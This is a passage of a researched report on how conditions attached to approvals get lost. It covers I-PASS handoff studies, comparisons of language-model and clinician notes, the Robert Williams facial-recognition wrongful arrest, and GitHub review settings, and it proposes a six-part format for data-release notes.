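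Later roll-outs of the full bundle mostly confirm that doctors communicate more. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2022) report that across 32 hospitals and several specialties, the share of spoken handoffs with a good contingency plan rose from 29% to 78%, and the share with a read-back from 31% to 83%. Harm also fell sharply, according to the headline of a 2022 Medical Xpress article, *Improved hospital 'handoffs' cut adverse events by almost half*.

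Christopher Landrigan, one of the I-PASS researchers, says in Relias Media's *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication* that harmful errors fall by 30% to 50% in hospitals that implement the programme effectively. This range excludes hospitals where the programme failed to take hold. Full implementation typically takes two or three years.

The only randomised trial among these studies found no reduction in harm. *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* describes how six children's intensive care units in Argentina adopted a Spanish version of I-PASS at different times, so units still waiting served as a comparison. Handoffs became more complete and took no longer. But the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without I-PASS, according to the abstract in *BMJ子刊:在阿根廷的儿科重症监护病房中改善交接和减少不良事件的计划的实施* (2021). The margin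 of error runs from 26% fewer events to 34% more. A moderate benefit is still possible, though probably not one as large as the 30% reduction in the nine-hospital study.

The studies give good evidence that I-PASS training makes people pass on more conditions and check them more often. The evidence that this prevents harm is promising but mixed. It comes from conversations between doctors who could question each other, so an office that copies only the headings onto a form has little reason to expect a 23% fall in errors.

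### Rewriting the dataset note

The analyst's note opens with "fine" and leaves out who should remove the IDs, who should check, and what happens if nobody does. The table gives a fuller version in six parts. The times are rough guesses for this invented case and exclude the work of deleting the columns.

| Element | In the analyst's note | Loss it prevents | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Do not send this file yet | A form or a hurried approver reduces the judgement to "fine" | A few seconds |
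| Condition | Delete the customer ID and loyalty-card columns from version 3 of the export, because our database links both to names | Nobody records the condition, or the engineer removes only part of what the analyst meant | 1 minute |
| Who checks | Ruth Baker, privacy team | The head of data and the engineer each assume that the other has dealt with it | 1 minute, including asking her |
| What counts as proof | A list of the columns in the file that is about to go out, with the file's checksum | Someone confirms the condition without looking, or sends a different file | 5 minutes to produce and compare |
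| Deadline | Check by Thursday at 5 p.m., and check again if anyone re-exports the file | The condition was true once but no longer is | A few seconds, plus 5 minutes for each new check |
| If unmet | Do not send, and return the request to Ruth Baker | Silence turns into approval | A few seconds to write, but possibly days of delay |

The old note, "fine if the IDs are removed", is logically equivalent to the new one, "do not send yet", but a head of data who reads only the first few words leaks the data with the old note and delays a research project with the new one. I-PASS puts severity first for a similar reason, yet about half of the handoffs in the Geneva study left it until the end. The language models that Sun and colleagues tested also responded far better to an explicit stop label than to the missing requirement alone.

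The condition should be specific enough for someone who has never spoken to the analyst to check it. "Anonymise the data" would leave the engineer to decide what counts as anonymous, whereas anyone can check whether a particular column has been removed. A specific condition covers only what the analyst thought of, but stating the reason for it partly makes up for this. An engineer who knows that the problem is a link to customers' names may also ask about a column of email addresses.

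A handoff can list tasks without saying who will do them or by when. In *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, Osman, Hamed and colleagues (2025) audited I-PASS handoffs at a Sudanese hospital before training, after it, and again after further training. Every handoff included a to-do list. The share that also gave a timeline and an owner fell from 78% to 42% after the first training, then rose to 100% after the second. Read-backs fell from 38% to 3%, then rose to 88%.

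The audit covered fewer than 200 handoffs and did not measure what happened to patients, but its results suggest that people learning a long form may at first neglect the parts that assign responsibility. An organisation introducing the six elements should therefore check completed notes more than once. In the orthopaedic department mentioned earlier, doctors used the contingency field less and less. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, which describes another Sudanese audit, credits short daily reminders at morning meetings with keeping doctors' attention on the format.

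Proof takes the most time because somebody has to open the file. The checksum is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and a different file will almost certainly have a different code. Ruth Baker records the code when she checks the columns, and the engineer compares it with the code of the file he is about to send. If the research team has refreshed the export since then, the codes will not match. For a dataset with nothing more sensitive than shop opening hours, this would be excessive, and the engineer's word would probably be enough.

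The last line of the analyst's note makes refusal the default if nobody replies by the deadline. At the Shanghai hospital, by contrast, a pharmacist's silence counted as consent to a prescription. Defaulting to refusal suits a research dataset, which can usually wait a week. When a delay could cause serious harm, as with an urgent prescription, the note should instead name a second person who can decide before the deadline.

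Together, the six elements add about eight minutes to each conditional approval. If 40 of the company's 1,000 yearly requests needed a condition, this would add a little over five hours a year. Filling in the whole form for all 1,000 requests would take more than 130 hours, and staff would probably treat it the way the doctors in Atlanta treated theirs. Those doctors suggested writing full handoffs only for patients who were at risk or needed follow-up.

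For the other 960 requests, the analyst could write "no conditions". An empty field would leave the head of data unsure whether the analyst had found nothing or forgotten to fill it in. The nine-hospital study likewise counted a contingency plan as present if the doctor explicitly said that no problems were expected.

Even if her note is complete, the analyst can't tell from it what the head of data has understood. She can find out from a written read-back, in which he types what he is approving in his own words before signing, and she reads it before the file goes out. This would take him about half a minute. If he writes "approved with the ID columns hidden", she can tell him that hiding a column in a spreadsheet leaves the data in the file, so the engineer has to delete the columns. The form should not let him paste in her text, since he could then confirm the condition without reading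 it. The read-back works only if the approval page displays her note.

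## Notes written by a language model compared with notes written by people

The six-part note adds about eight minutes to each conditional approval. A language model could draft most of it in seconds from the export and the analyst's comments. Developers often ask for such drafts as structured output, where the model fills in fixed, named fields, such as verdict, condition and evidence, instead of writing free text. These fields prevent some of the information loss that occurs when people write notes, but they also cause information to be lost in other ways.

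### One condition in three forms

Suppose the analyst decides that the university may have the dataset once someone deletes the customer IDs and loyalty-card numbers. She could write this as free text or fill in a template, or a model could turn her comments into a record with named fields.

| Form | What it might contain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Had a look at the purchases export. Fine to share once the IDs are out, loyalty cards too." | She doesn't mention who should delete the columns, and a hurried reader stops at "fine" |
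| Template filled in by the analyst | Findings: customer IDs, loyalty-card numbers. Conditions: see findings. Decision: approved | The conditions box points to a description of the file, which doesn't tell anyone to delete anything |
| Record filled in by a model | Verdict: approve. Condition: remove customer IDs. Evidence: column 3. Confidence: 0.93 | The model has dropped the loyalty-card numbers, and a program that reads only the verdict releases the file |

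Writers can include any condition in free text, but nothing prompts them to do so. Template headings, such as those in I-PASS for doctors, provide that prompt, though writers can still leave a box empty or write "see above". With named fields, software can also reject a record if a required field is empty or contains the wrong kind of value.

That check guarantees only that the field isn't empty. The text could be false or trivial, or cover only half of what the analyst meant, as in the table. A required field can also create errors. About 960 of the company's 1,000 yearly requests need no condition. If the form doesn't accept "no conditions" as an answer, a model has to make up a condition for each one, which can cause alert fatigue.

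The verdict field is a bigger problem. If it accepts only "approve" and "reject", it drops the condition, as the analyst's two buttons did. Adding a third value, such as "hold until the condition is met", fixes this. Software can then refuse any record that combines "approve" with a condition, which would be much harder to check in free text.

If the condition names a column, a short program can also check whether the file contains that column, but it can't check whether deleting the column is enough.

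### How models fill in fixed sections

Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, tried to reduce omissions by giving models a more detailed template. They asked the models to write the daily progress note from transcripts of simulated intensive-care rounds, in which doctors, nurses and other staff discuss each patient. With an early version of the instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out 29% of the expected items from the test case. Omissions fell to 17% with the next version, which asked for more detail and required a section on orders and medications.

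However, the models filled in sections on topics the team had never discussed. The template listed most organ systems, and one model's notes gave a likely cause for a patient's anaemia and ruled out a transfusion, although nobody on the rounds had mentioned either. Another entry included a plan for the team to clarify a patient's code status, meaning whether to attempt resuscitation. Nobody had said that, and a doctor on the next shift could easily assume from the entry that a colleague was going to have the conversation.

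In one case from the study, a team planned to start a blood-pressure drug later that day, once the patient confirmed taking it at home. Both models tested in the second phase recorded the plan but left out the condition.

Across five cases, the newer of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, omitted 9% of the items, compared with 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also added more unsupported items (3.9% against 1.3%), though that difference could be due to chance. Its notes were twice as long, so reviewers have more to read. Verma and colleagues cite a study in which trainee doctors also omitted data, leaving 23% out of their written notes and 42% out of their spoken presentations. But the trainees had to find the data in patients' records, whereas the models only had to summarise what a team had said, so these figures don't show whether models or people leave out more.

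### Summaries by models and by doctors

Most of the direct comparisons come from hospitals and concern summaries of a patient's stay. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of notes for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. Simple rules copied test results, vital signs and medications from the record, and a version of Llama 2 wrote the patient's story, the possible diagnoses and the immediate plan. Three emergency physicians rated the model's note and the doctor's note for 50 patients.

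Three physicians preferred the doctors' notes to the model's for both usefulness (4.36 against 4.04 out of 5) and safety (4.50 against 4.06). The physicians had helped to prepare the model's training notes, so they had no obvious reason to judge it harshly. The model's notes scored higher on automated measures of overlap with reference notes, probably because the research team had edited the reference notes in the style it trained the model on. An organisation that evaluates model notes with automated overlap scores alone could therefore choose the worse notes.

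*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of GPT-4o, a general model used without special training. It compared 292 discharge summaries written by doctors at a Dutch hospital, for patients discharged in one week of April 2025, with unedited versions that GPT-4o wrote from the same patients' notes. Two of eight clinicians rated each pair without knowing which version was the doctor's. They found the model's versions less complete, equally correct and more concise. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. For nine patients, neither reviewer trusted the model's version, whereas every doctor's version was trusted by at least one reviewer.

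Reviewers gave 20 of the model's summaries a very low completeness score, and nine of these lacked a management plan, the part most likely to contain a condition. The model's summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the doctors', which may explain some of the gaps. Mehri and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may have recognised the model's style and so trusted it less.

The reviewers could not see the patients' records. They could notice a missing fact only if the text or the other version hinted at it, and they would have missed a plausible invention, so the finding that both versions were equally correct, with no inventions, is weak. The comparison also favours doctors in one respect, because it includes only letters they had finished. Only 300 of the 1,065 patients the hospital discharged that week had a finished letter. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted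 Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that ordinary discharge reports are often late as well as incomplete.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in Seoul in which the model did better than the physicians. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then took an hour's break and edited a model's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians rated the manual notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts without knowing which was which. The median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 when the physicians edited drafts, but some of the saving was probably because they had already seen each case.

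The researchers also audited the 50 raw drafts and found six with an omission and one with an invention. They then checked the six physicians' manual notes for the omitted items. In 21 of the 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. The audit began with the model's omissions and didn't look for items that only the physicians had missed, so this result doesn't show that physicians omit more than the model.

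Song and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the omitted items were not very important. People and models may instead tend to overlook the same things, in which case a physician would be a poor check on the model's omissions. The physicians were better at catching the invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of them deleted it from the draft, but the least experienced left it in.

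The closest test of named fields against a human template is a small randomised trial in a Kyoto eye department. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, asked 17 doctors to write a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six invented patients. One group filled in templates by hand. The other edited drafts in which a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, had filled in the same templates. The software restricted the model's output to JSON, a common format for named fields. Experts also rated the unedited drafts. The table compares the main ratings from four of these studies.

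| Study and measure | Model alone | Doctor alone | Doctor editing a model's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman and colleagues, mean completeness out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.16 | Not tested |
| Mehri and colleagues, median completeness out of 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Not tested |
| Song and colleagues, mean completeness out of 5 | 4.34 | 4.03 | 4.23 |
| Takayama and colleagues, summaries, mean quality out of 10 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
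| Takayama and colleagues, referrals, mean quality out of 10 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

In Kyoto, doctors who filled in the templates themselves produced better documents than the model did with the same templates, so the model's named fields did not make up for its weaker content. Model drafts edited by doctors scored highest, but their advantage over documents doctors wrote themselves was statistically clear only for referrals. For each patient, a single expert rated all the documents, so the scores may partly reflect that expert's taste. Doctors who had drafts were not clearly faster than those who did not.

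The Seoul model may have done better because its developers trained it on nearly 600 selected cases from the same department. The comparison was also easier, because the physicians there spent only about a minute on each manual note. Whether a model's note is more complete than a person's evidently depends on how much time and help the person has. A model is less likely to outperform an analyst who spends eight minutes on one condition than a doctor at the end of a shift. All the models in the table are several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher.

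These ratings are only indirect evidence about conditions. A hospital summary contains dozens of facts and can score well with one missing. But only one or two facts matter in the data office's note, so if the model omits the loyalty-card numbers, the note fails however well it describes the rest of the file.

### What people change in a draft

The amount of editing a draft needs is another way to measure its quality. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, compared model-written and doctor-written accounts of 100 hospital stays in New York. Ten trainee doctors read each patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each account, without knowing who had written it. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

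The gap in editing is smaller than it looks because the model's accounts were longer. The trainees changed about 617 characters in the model's accounts and 782 in the doctors', a difference that could be due to chance. Light editing can also mean that the editor missed something. When senior doctors compared the edited versions, they found the model-based ones more complete but more likely to contain inventions. They judged the doctor-based version freer of inventions in 26% of comparisons and the model-based version in 9.5%. Small and colleagues report that most of the inventions were minor, and they attribute many to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. They have since linked each fact in a draft to the note it came from, so that doctors can check it quickly.

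Links of that kind help readers catch invented facts but not omissions, since a missing fact has no link to click. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded conversations, makes the same distinction. An editor can correct an error on the page, but has to know what should have been there to spot an omission. In the data office, an analyst who checks the model's record against the file would notice if it named a column that didn't exist, but she could easily miss that it left out the loyalty-card numbers unless she had made her own list before reading the record.

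### Narrow questions and missing warnings

A form with fields for customer IDs, postcodes and phone numbers may not cover a danger in the file. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether language models mention dangers they weren't asked about. Each of the 64 invented radiology descriptions in the experiment contained a lung nodule and a separate emergency, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lung and heart.

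When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models usually did the requested work properly. GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases, so it would have scored highly on a test of that task alone.

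Shin then tried three flagship models on 24 of the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the emergency in at most 9% of cases when the request was narrow. GPT-5 never did, although it gave few usable answers. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases. In a further test, it did so 96% of the time even when the instructions forbade mentioning other findings. Results differed more between companies than between small and large models from the same company, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model will give warnings it wasn't asked for.

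This is a single-author preprint with invented cases, and other language models judged the answers. It varied the instructions and not the output format, so its relevance to fixed fields is an inference. The inference is more plausible because a single question about the nodule cut reports of the emergency from 100% to nearly zero. Those answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request. With three questions the answers grew longer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the emergency in 88% of cases, while OpenAI's models still never did. A form that allows only a few words per field might have a similar effect to the single question.

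People also miss things outside the question they were given. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists overlooked signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. A human analyst who fills in the same narrow form may therefore do no better than a model. The experiment had no human group, so it doesn't show which would miss more.

In a small test of a second, open-ended check, Shin gave another model the original description and the narrow report and asked it to flag any critical finding that the report had omitted. The second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered the emergency in all 24 cases. It had left out about half of the emergencies when it was given the narrow task itself, so the improvement came more from the question than from the model. The check needs the original material, because a model that sees only the narrow report cannot tell what was left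 out.

The check also raised a false alert on 3 of 24 cases without an emergency. At that rate, the data office would get about 120 false alerts a year from its 980 harmless requests, more than twice as many as its scanner produces. Catching an unexpected column of medical codes may be worth the six or so hours needed to review them at three minutes each, but the extra alerts would add to alert fatigue. A free-text field labelled "anything else the approver should know" would take less effort, though the study did not test one.

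### Confidence scores and hedged wording

Structured records often include a confidence field, such as the 0.93 in the first table. The number is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts it marks 0.9 are correct, about 60% of those it marks 0.6, and so on. The format doesn't ensure calibration. A model can write a confidence figure the same way it writes the rest of the record, and software that checks the field will accept any number between 0 and 1.

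To check the figures, the data office could have someone judge a sample of cases from the original files without seeing the model's verdicts. If 45 out of 50 verdicts marked 0.9 are correct, the model looks well calibrated, but the sample is so small that the true accuracy could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. The office would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

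A well-calibrated score can still be useless. Of the company's 1,000 requests, 980 are harmless, so a model that marked every request "harmless, 0.98" would be perfectly calibrated and would miss all 20 dangerous ones. The score helps only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. If the head of data opens only the files with a score below 0.9, he will never see the mistakes in the others.

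A single confidence score also combines several claims. A model may be right that column 3 contains customer IDs but wrong that deleting the column makes the file safe. Separate scores for the finding and the condition would be more informative, but neither would cover a danger that the record doesn't mention. GPT-4o could reasonably have reported high confidence in its nodule work-ups even though it left out the collapsed lungs.

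People usually express doubt in words, and a model that fills in fields has to recognise it. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, tested this on 203 invented conversations between nurses at shift change. Two nurses marked what each conversation covered and where the speaker sounded uncertain. The researchers used three quarters of the conversations to improve the models' instructions and the rest to test them. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

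GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 at detecting whether a conversation covered topics such as allergies or the risk of falls. It scored 0.41 at finding uncertain wording in general, which included hints, second-hand information, vague timing and tasks without an owner, such as "Bloods to be checked later". It scored 0.84 when the speaker openly admitted not knowing something, but the test set contained few such statements.

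The score is low partly because the nurses hardly agreed with each other about uncertain wording. Their agreement was 0.12 for uncertainty and 0.75 for topics, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If experienced nurses can't agree on whether a sentence is uncertain, a model can't reliably put the uncertainty in the right field. The analyst can avoid the problem by writing "I have not checked the loyalty-card column" instead of "the loyalty cards should be fine".

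Doubt can also disappear when people edit a draft. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 medical visits and lists expressing diagnostic certainty among the five main types of edit. The clinician may know something the recording didn't capture, so the edit may well be right, but the next reader can't tell from a confident sentence how uncertain the draft was. Models can remove doubt too. In the intensive-care study, they occasionally corrected an apparent error in the transcript without marking the change. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous even when the correction is right, and suggest having the model flag the correction.

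### Whether better notes lead to better decisions

Studies of model-written notes have mostly measured the notes themselves. Organisations also need to know whether people make better decisions after reading them and whether less harm follows, but there is much less evidence on these questions.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* comes closer to measuring the effect on readers. Readers rated the AI-generated letter easier to read and understand (median 4, against 2 for the original) and felt more able to follow its instructions without further explanation (3.5 against 2). But people can feel well informed and still lack something important, as the interns in Chicago did.

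A direct test would be to give approvers the same case with different notes and count how many release the file. Sun and colleagues did something similar with language models as the readers. Repeating the experiment with people and the three forms of the dataset condition would be fairly easy, and would also show whether a neat record with a confidence score makes approvers less likely to open the file.

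In the hospital studies, experts judged what harm might result if someone acted on the note. In New York, they identified an omission that could cause a serious but not life-threatening safety problem in 13 of 150 ratings of the model's notes and in none of the ratings of the doctors' notes. In Kyoto, experts rated the potential for harm about the same for unedited drafts as for handwritten documents. Most errors in the intensive-care notes seemed likely to cause little or no harm, but those notes were about invented patients.

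Such judgements can identify dangerous notes, but they can't replace counting errors among real patients, as the I-PASS researchers did. More complete notes may not reduce harm, as in the Argentine trial of I-PASS. If a hospital or data office finds that its model writes more complete notes than its staff, it should still check whether fewer patients come to harm or fewer files go out with the IDs in them.

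## Keeping a condition visible until it is met

A person or a model may write down a condition correctly, but the note often passes through several more people before anyone acts on it. Police facial recognition is a well-documented example, because a lawsuit in Detroit made much of the paperwork public. The software compares a photo of an unknown person with a database and lists the most similar faces. Michigan's state police send the result to detectives with a warning that it is only an investigative lead, which means it is a reason to look into someone but not enough evidence to arrest him. The identification is therefore conditional on further investigation confirming it.

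### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, in front of his wife and two daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped him sue, and most of the details below come from its *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The complaint gives Williams's side, and Detroit later settled without admitting liability. But senior police officials had publicly conceded several of the main points, and the examiner who ran the search described it under oath.

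The examiner, Jennifer Coulson of the state police, entered a still from the shop's security video. In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), she says that two algorithms each returned 243 faces, ranked by similarity, while a search of the FBI's database returned nothing. A driving-licence photo of Williams ranked ninth in one list, and he was not in the other.

Coulson compared the faces feature by feature and chose Williams. She evidently understood the condition, since she objected in her testimony to the word "identified" and called such a match a "viable candidate" for the police to look into. Her lead report included the warning, and she emailed it to a colleague for peer review and, after the colleague agreed, to Detroit. Neither recipient got the two lists or Coulson's notes on the comparison, which would have shown how weak the lead was, so neither could see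 that one of the algorithms had not picked out Williams. When a lawyer asked Coulson what she had done with that fact, she answered, "Nothing." No protocol required her to do anything.

The warning at the top of the report, in bold capitals and partly highlighted in red, stated that the document was not a positive identification or probable cause to arrest, and that further investigation was needed. Detective Donald Bussa took over the case two months later. The complaint doesn't establish that he read the warning, but in a sense he did investigate further. After failing to get the shop's staff to look at photos, he showed six, including one of Williams, to a security consultant who had seen the thief only in the same dark video. She picked Williams, but according to the complaint, a detective had already told her about the facial recognition match, and she compared the six photos with a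 still she had brought along.

Her choice added almost nothing, because she had repeated the software's comparison using the same footage. But the warning didn't specify what would count as further investigation, so a detective could tell himself he had done some.

Bussa then wrote a warrant request that omitted the warning. According to PBS, the request instead stated that "Facial Recognition came back with a hit". It also left out that the consultant had not witnessed the theft. A sergeant in the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, signed it because nobody in Bussa's chain of command was in. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved it. According to the complaint, Bussa did not send them the video, and they relied on his description of the evidence.

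After the arrest, two officers showed Williams the still. He held it up beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in the picture.

Detroit's procedure did require proof at a later step, because a magistrate may issue an arrest warrant only on probable cause. But the three approvers judged that proof from a summary written by the person seeking their approval. The case therefore supports the lesson that whoever makes a later check needs both the original warning and the evidence that addresses it.

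### Was it one careless detective?

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, called the investigation "sloppy". The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) gives reason to doubt that the problem was limited to one careless detective and that the warning works well enough elsewhere. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the reporters found 23 police departments with detailed records of how they used facial recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software picked out, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Another 17 departments provided too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to confirm a match.

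The Post also examined eight wrongful arrests. Police had not checked alibis in six and had failed to collect key evidence in five (Fortune, 2025). Some officers had described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match".

These figures can't show how often officers ignore the warning. The 15 counts departments, not arrests, the eight cases attracted attention because they went wrong, and some departments' reports may have carried a weaker warning or none. They do show that the problem extends well beyond one detective. The ACLU of Georgia has since counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests. In at least seven, police had gone straight from a match to a photo lineup. The software picks someone who resembles the suspect, so a witness will tend to choose him over people who look less like the suspect, even if he is innocent. The lineup then partly repeats the software's error while appearing to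 confirm the match independently.

### What Detroit changed

Detroit first tried adding reviewers. In September 2019, less than a month after the magistrate approved the warrant for Williams, the department restricted facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions and required two further reviews of each match. The new policy would have ruled out a facial recognition search over stolen watches, but it did not apply to warrants already issued, so police arrested Williams four months later on the existing warrant.

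Craig said the September policy would have prevented the arrest if it had come earlier. In 2023, with that policy in force, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another false match. According to Biometric Update, Woodruff was visibly pregnant, but witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant, and the detective did not go back to ask them. The extra reviewers' job was to check the match, and nobody checked what the detective did with it afterwards. In August 2023, the department began requiring two captains to review warrant requests in facial recognition cases.

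Williams's settlement made the later check much more specific. The city paid him $300,000, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. They include the following:

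- A detective must attach the lead report, with its warning, to any request for a warrant against the person it names.
- A match plus a lineup is not enough for an arrest. The detective also needs independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records.
- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup. The officer running it must not know which photo shows the suspect, and nobody may mention facial recognition to the witness.
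- The detective's commanding officer and the commander of investigations must both approve in writing before an arrest or a warrant request.

The two commanders sign a form with boxes for the kinds of evidence found, including a DNA match, a fingerprint hit and witness statements. Under this procedure, a sergeant from timekeeping could not have signed in the Williams case. The request would have reached the prosecutor with the warning attached, and the evidence boxes would have been hard to fill in honestly.

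The lead report must now include the quality of the photo and the number of other pictures of the same person in the database, but the form still has no field for the candidate's rank or for a second algorithm's failure to find him. Three of the evidence boxes are labelled "Other", and a commander in a hurry could sign below a weak entry. The settlement also orders the department's own civil rights division to audit arrests made since 2017 that followed a match and to tell prosecutors about any without independent evidence. An audit of arrests made after the new form was introduced would better test whether it works.

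### Approvals in code review

Programmers use tools that can block an action until someone approves it. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", other people review it, and someone merges it into the main program. A reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. Reviewers often approve and comment at the same time, known as "approve with comments".

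Suppose the engineer in the data office writes a script to send the university a new export every month. The analyst approves it with the comment "fine once you drop the loyalty-card column too". GitHub records this as an approval, and her condition does not affect whether the script can be merged. If the engineer has switched on auto-merge, which merges a change as soon as it meets the project's requirements, the script may go live before he reads her comment.

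Approving with comments makes sense for a comment about a misspelt variable name, because it saves a second round of review. For a real condition, the analyst should choose "request changes". If the project requires reviews, this blocks the merge until she approves or someone with sufficient rights dismisses her review.

An approval can also become stale, meaning the code has changed since the reviewer looked at it. By default, GitHub keeps the approval when the engineer adds new code to the pull request. A project can turn on a setting that cancels approvals when the proposed code changes, and another that requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who last added code. Roughly like the checksum in the analyst's note, these settings tie the approval to one version. Neither helps when something outside the code changes. If a colleague adds a column of birth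 dates to the database and the script exports every column, the exported data becomes more sensitive even though the approved code hasn't changed.

Another setting blocks the merge until someone has marked every review conversation as resolved. The engineer who wrote the script can mark them resolved himself without changing any code. The setting covers only comments attached to the code, so a condition the analyst types into her review summary doesn't block the merge. She should attach it to the line that selects the columns.

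### Decisions without a recorded reason

These settings work only on what reviewers write down. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people decide on pull requests written by coding agents. Of 11,048 closed requests from popular open-source projects, 9,799 had human comments. The researchers closely read a sample of 717 of these, including the comments, test results and later changes.

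The researchers read 353 rejected requests. Of these, 126 (35.7%) had clear technical faults, such as failing tests, and 110 (31.2%) were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another change. The researchers could find no reason for the other 117 (33.1%). Two people classified each request independently and agreed closely, so careless reading is unlikely to explain those 117 cases.

The reviewer may have explained his reason in a chat or a meeting, so a missing record doesn't mean he had none. The sample is also slightly puzzling, because every request in it should have had a human comment, yet Peralta and colleagues describe many of the unexplained rejections as silent closures.

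Other studies give different rates, partly because they count different things. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reviewer feedback on 67.9% of the rejected requests in its sample. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 228 of 600 rejected requests (38%) as abandoned or never reviewed, often after long inactivity or an automatic closure. Unexplained rejections seem common, but it would be safest not to rely on any one percentage.

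A rejection often contains an unspoken condition, such as "not until there are tests". If the reviewer doesn't record it, the next person or agent to attempt the change can't know what would make it acceptable, and may repeat the fault or give up on a useful idea.

Approvals left even fewer traces. Of the 364 merged requests, 288 (79.1%) showed no sign that a reviewer had corrected the code or given feedback that led to a revision. Many of these changes may have been fine, but an auditor can't distinguish a reviewer who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong from one who never opened it. A rule that comments must be resolved also has no effect when the reviewer leaves none.

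### Four ways to carry a condition

The data office could attach "delete the loyalty-card column first" to the request in four ways.

| Method | What the approver sees | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | The whole condition and the reason for it, if he opens it | He approves without reading it, or the engineer marks it resolved without doing anything | Resolved comments with no later change to the code or file they concern |
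| Status label, such as "privacy hold" | That something is outstanding, but not what | Someone removes the label to get the case moving, or leaves it on so long that people stop noticing it | Approvals made while the label was on, or labels removed by the person who wanted the approval |
| Checklist item | Each condition by name, with or without a tick | Someone ticks the box without checking | Boxes ticked within seconds of each other, or before the final file existed |
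| Technical block | That he cannot go ahead, and why, if the designers included the reason | The program looks for the wrong column name, or staff find a way round it | Frequent bypasses, files sent by private email, or card numbers in a sample of released files |

The warning on Coulson's report was complete and prominent, but it worked like a comment because anyone who summarised the report could leave it out. Bussa's "hit" then worked like a status label and gave the approvers the wrong status.

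People can easily tick off a checklist item without doing what it requires. According to the ACLU complaint, Detroit officers ticked a box on a computer to confirm that they had read a new policy, but there was no system for checking whether they followed it. An item is harder to tick falsely if it requires proof, such as the list of columns in the analyst's six-part note.

A block is the only one of the four that still works if the head of data reads nothing. A short program could block any file with a column called "loyalty_card" from being sent. The block would still need the comment beside it, because an engineer who doesn't know the reason for it might rename the column.

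### The case against blocking everything

Comments and labels fail easily, but the first problem with using blocks instead is the number of them. Suppose the company's reviewers write 1,000 comments on code in a year, 50 of them real conditions and the rest suggestions or questions. If each comment blocks the merge, 95% of the blocks protect nothing, and alert fatigue will probably lead engineers to press "resolve" just as quickly on the other 50. Reviewers may also stop offering small suggestions if each one holds up a colleague's work. Many teams avoid this by marking minor comments as "nit", short for nitpick, to show that they are optional.

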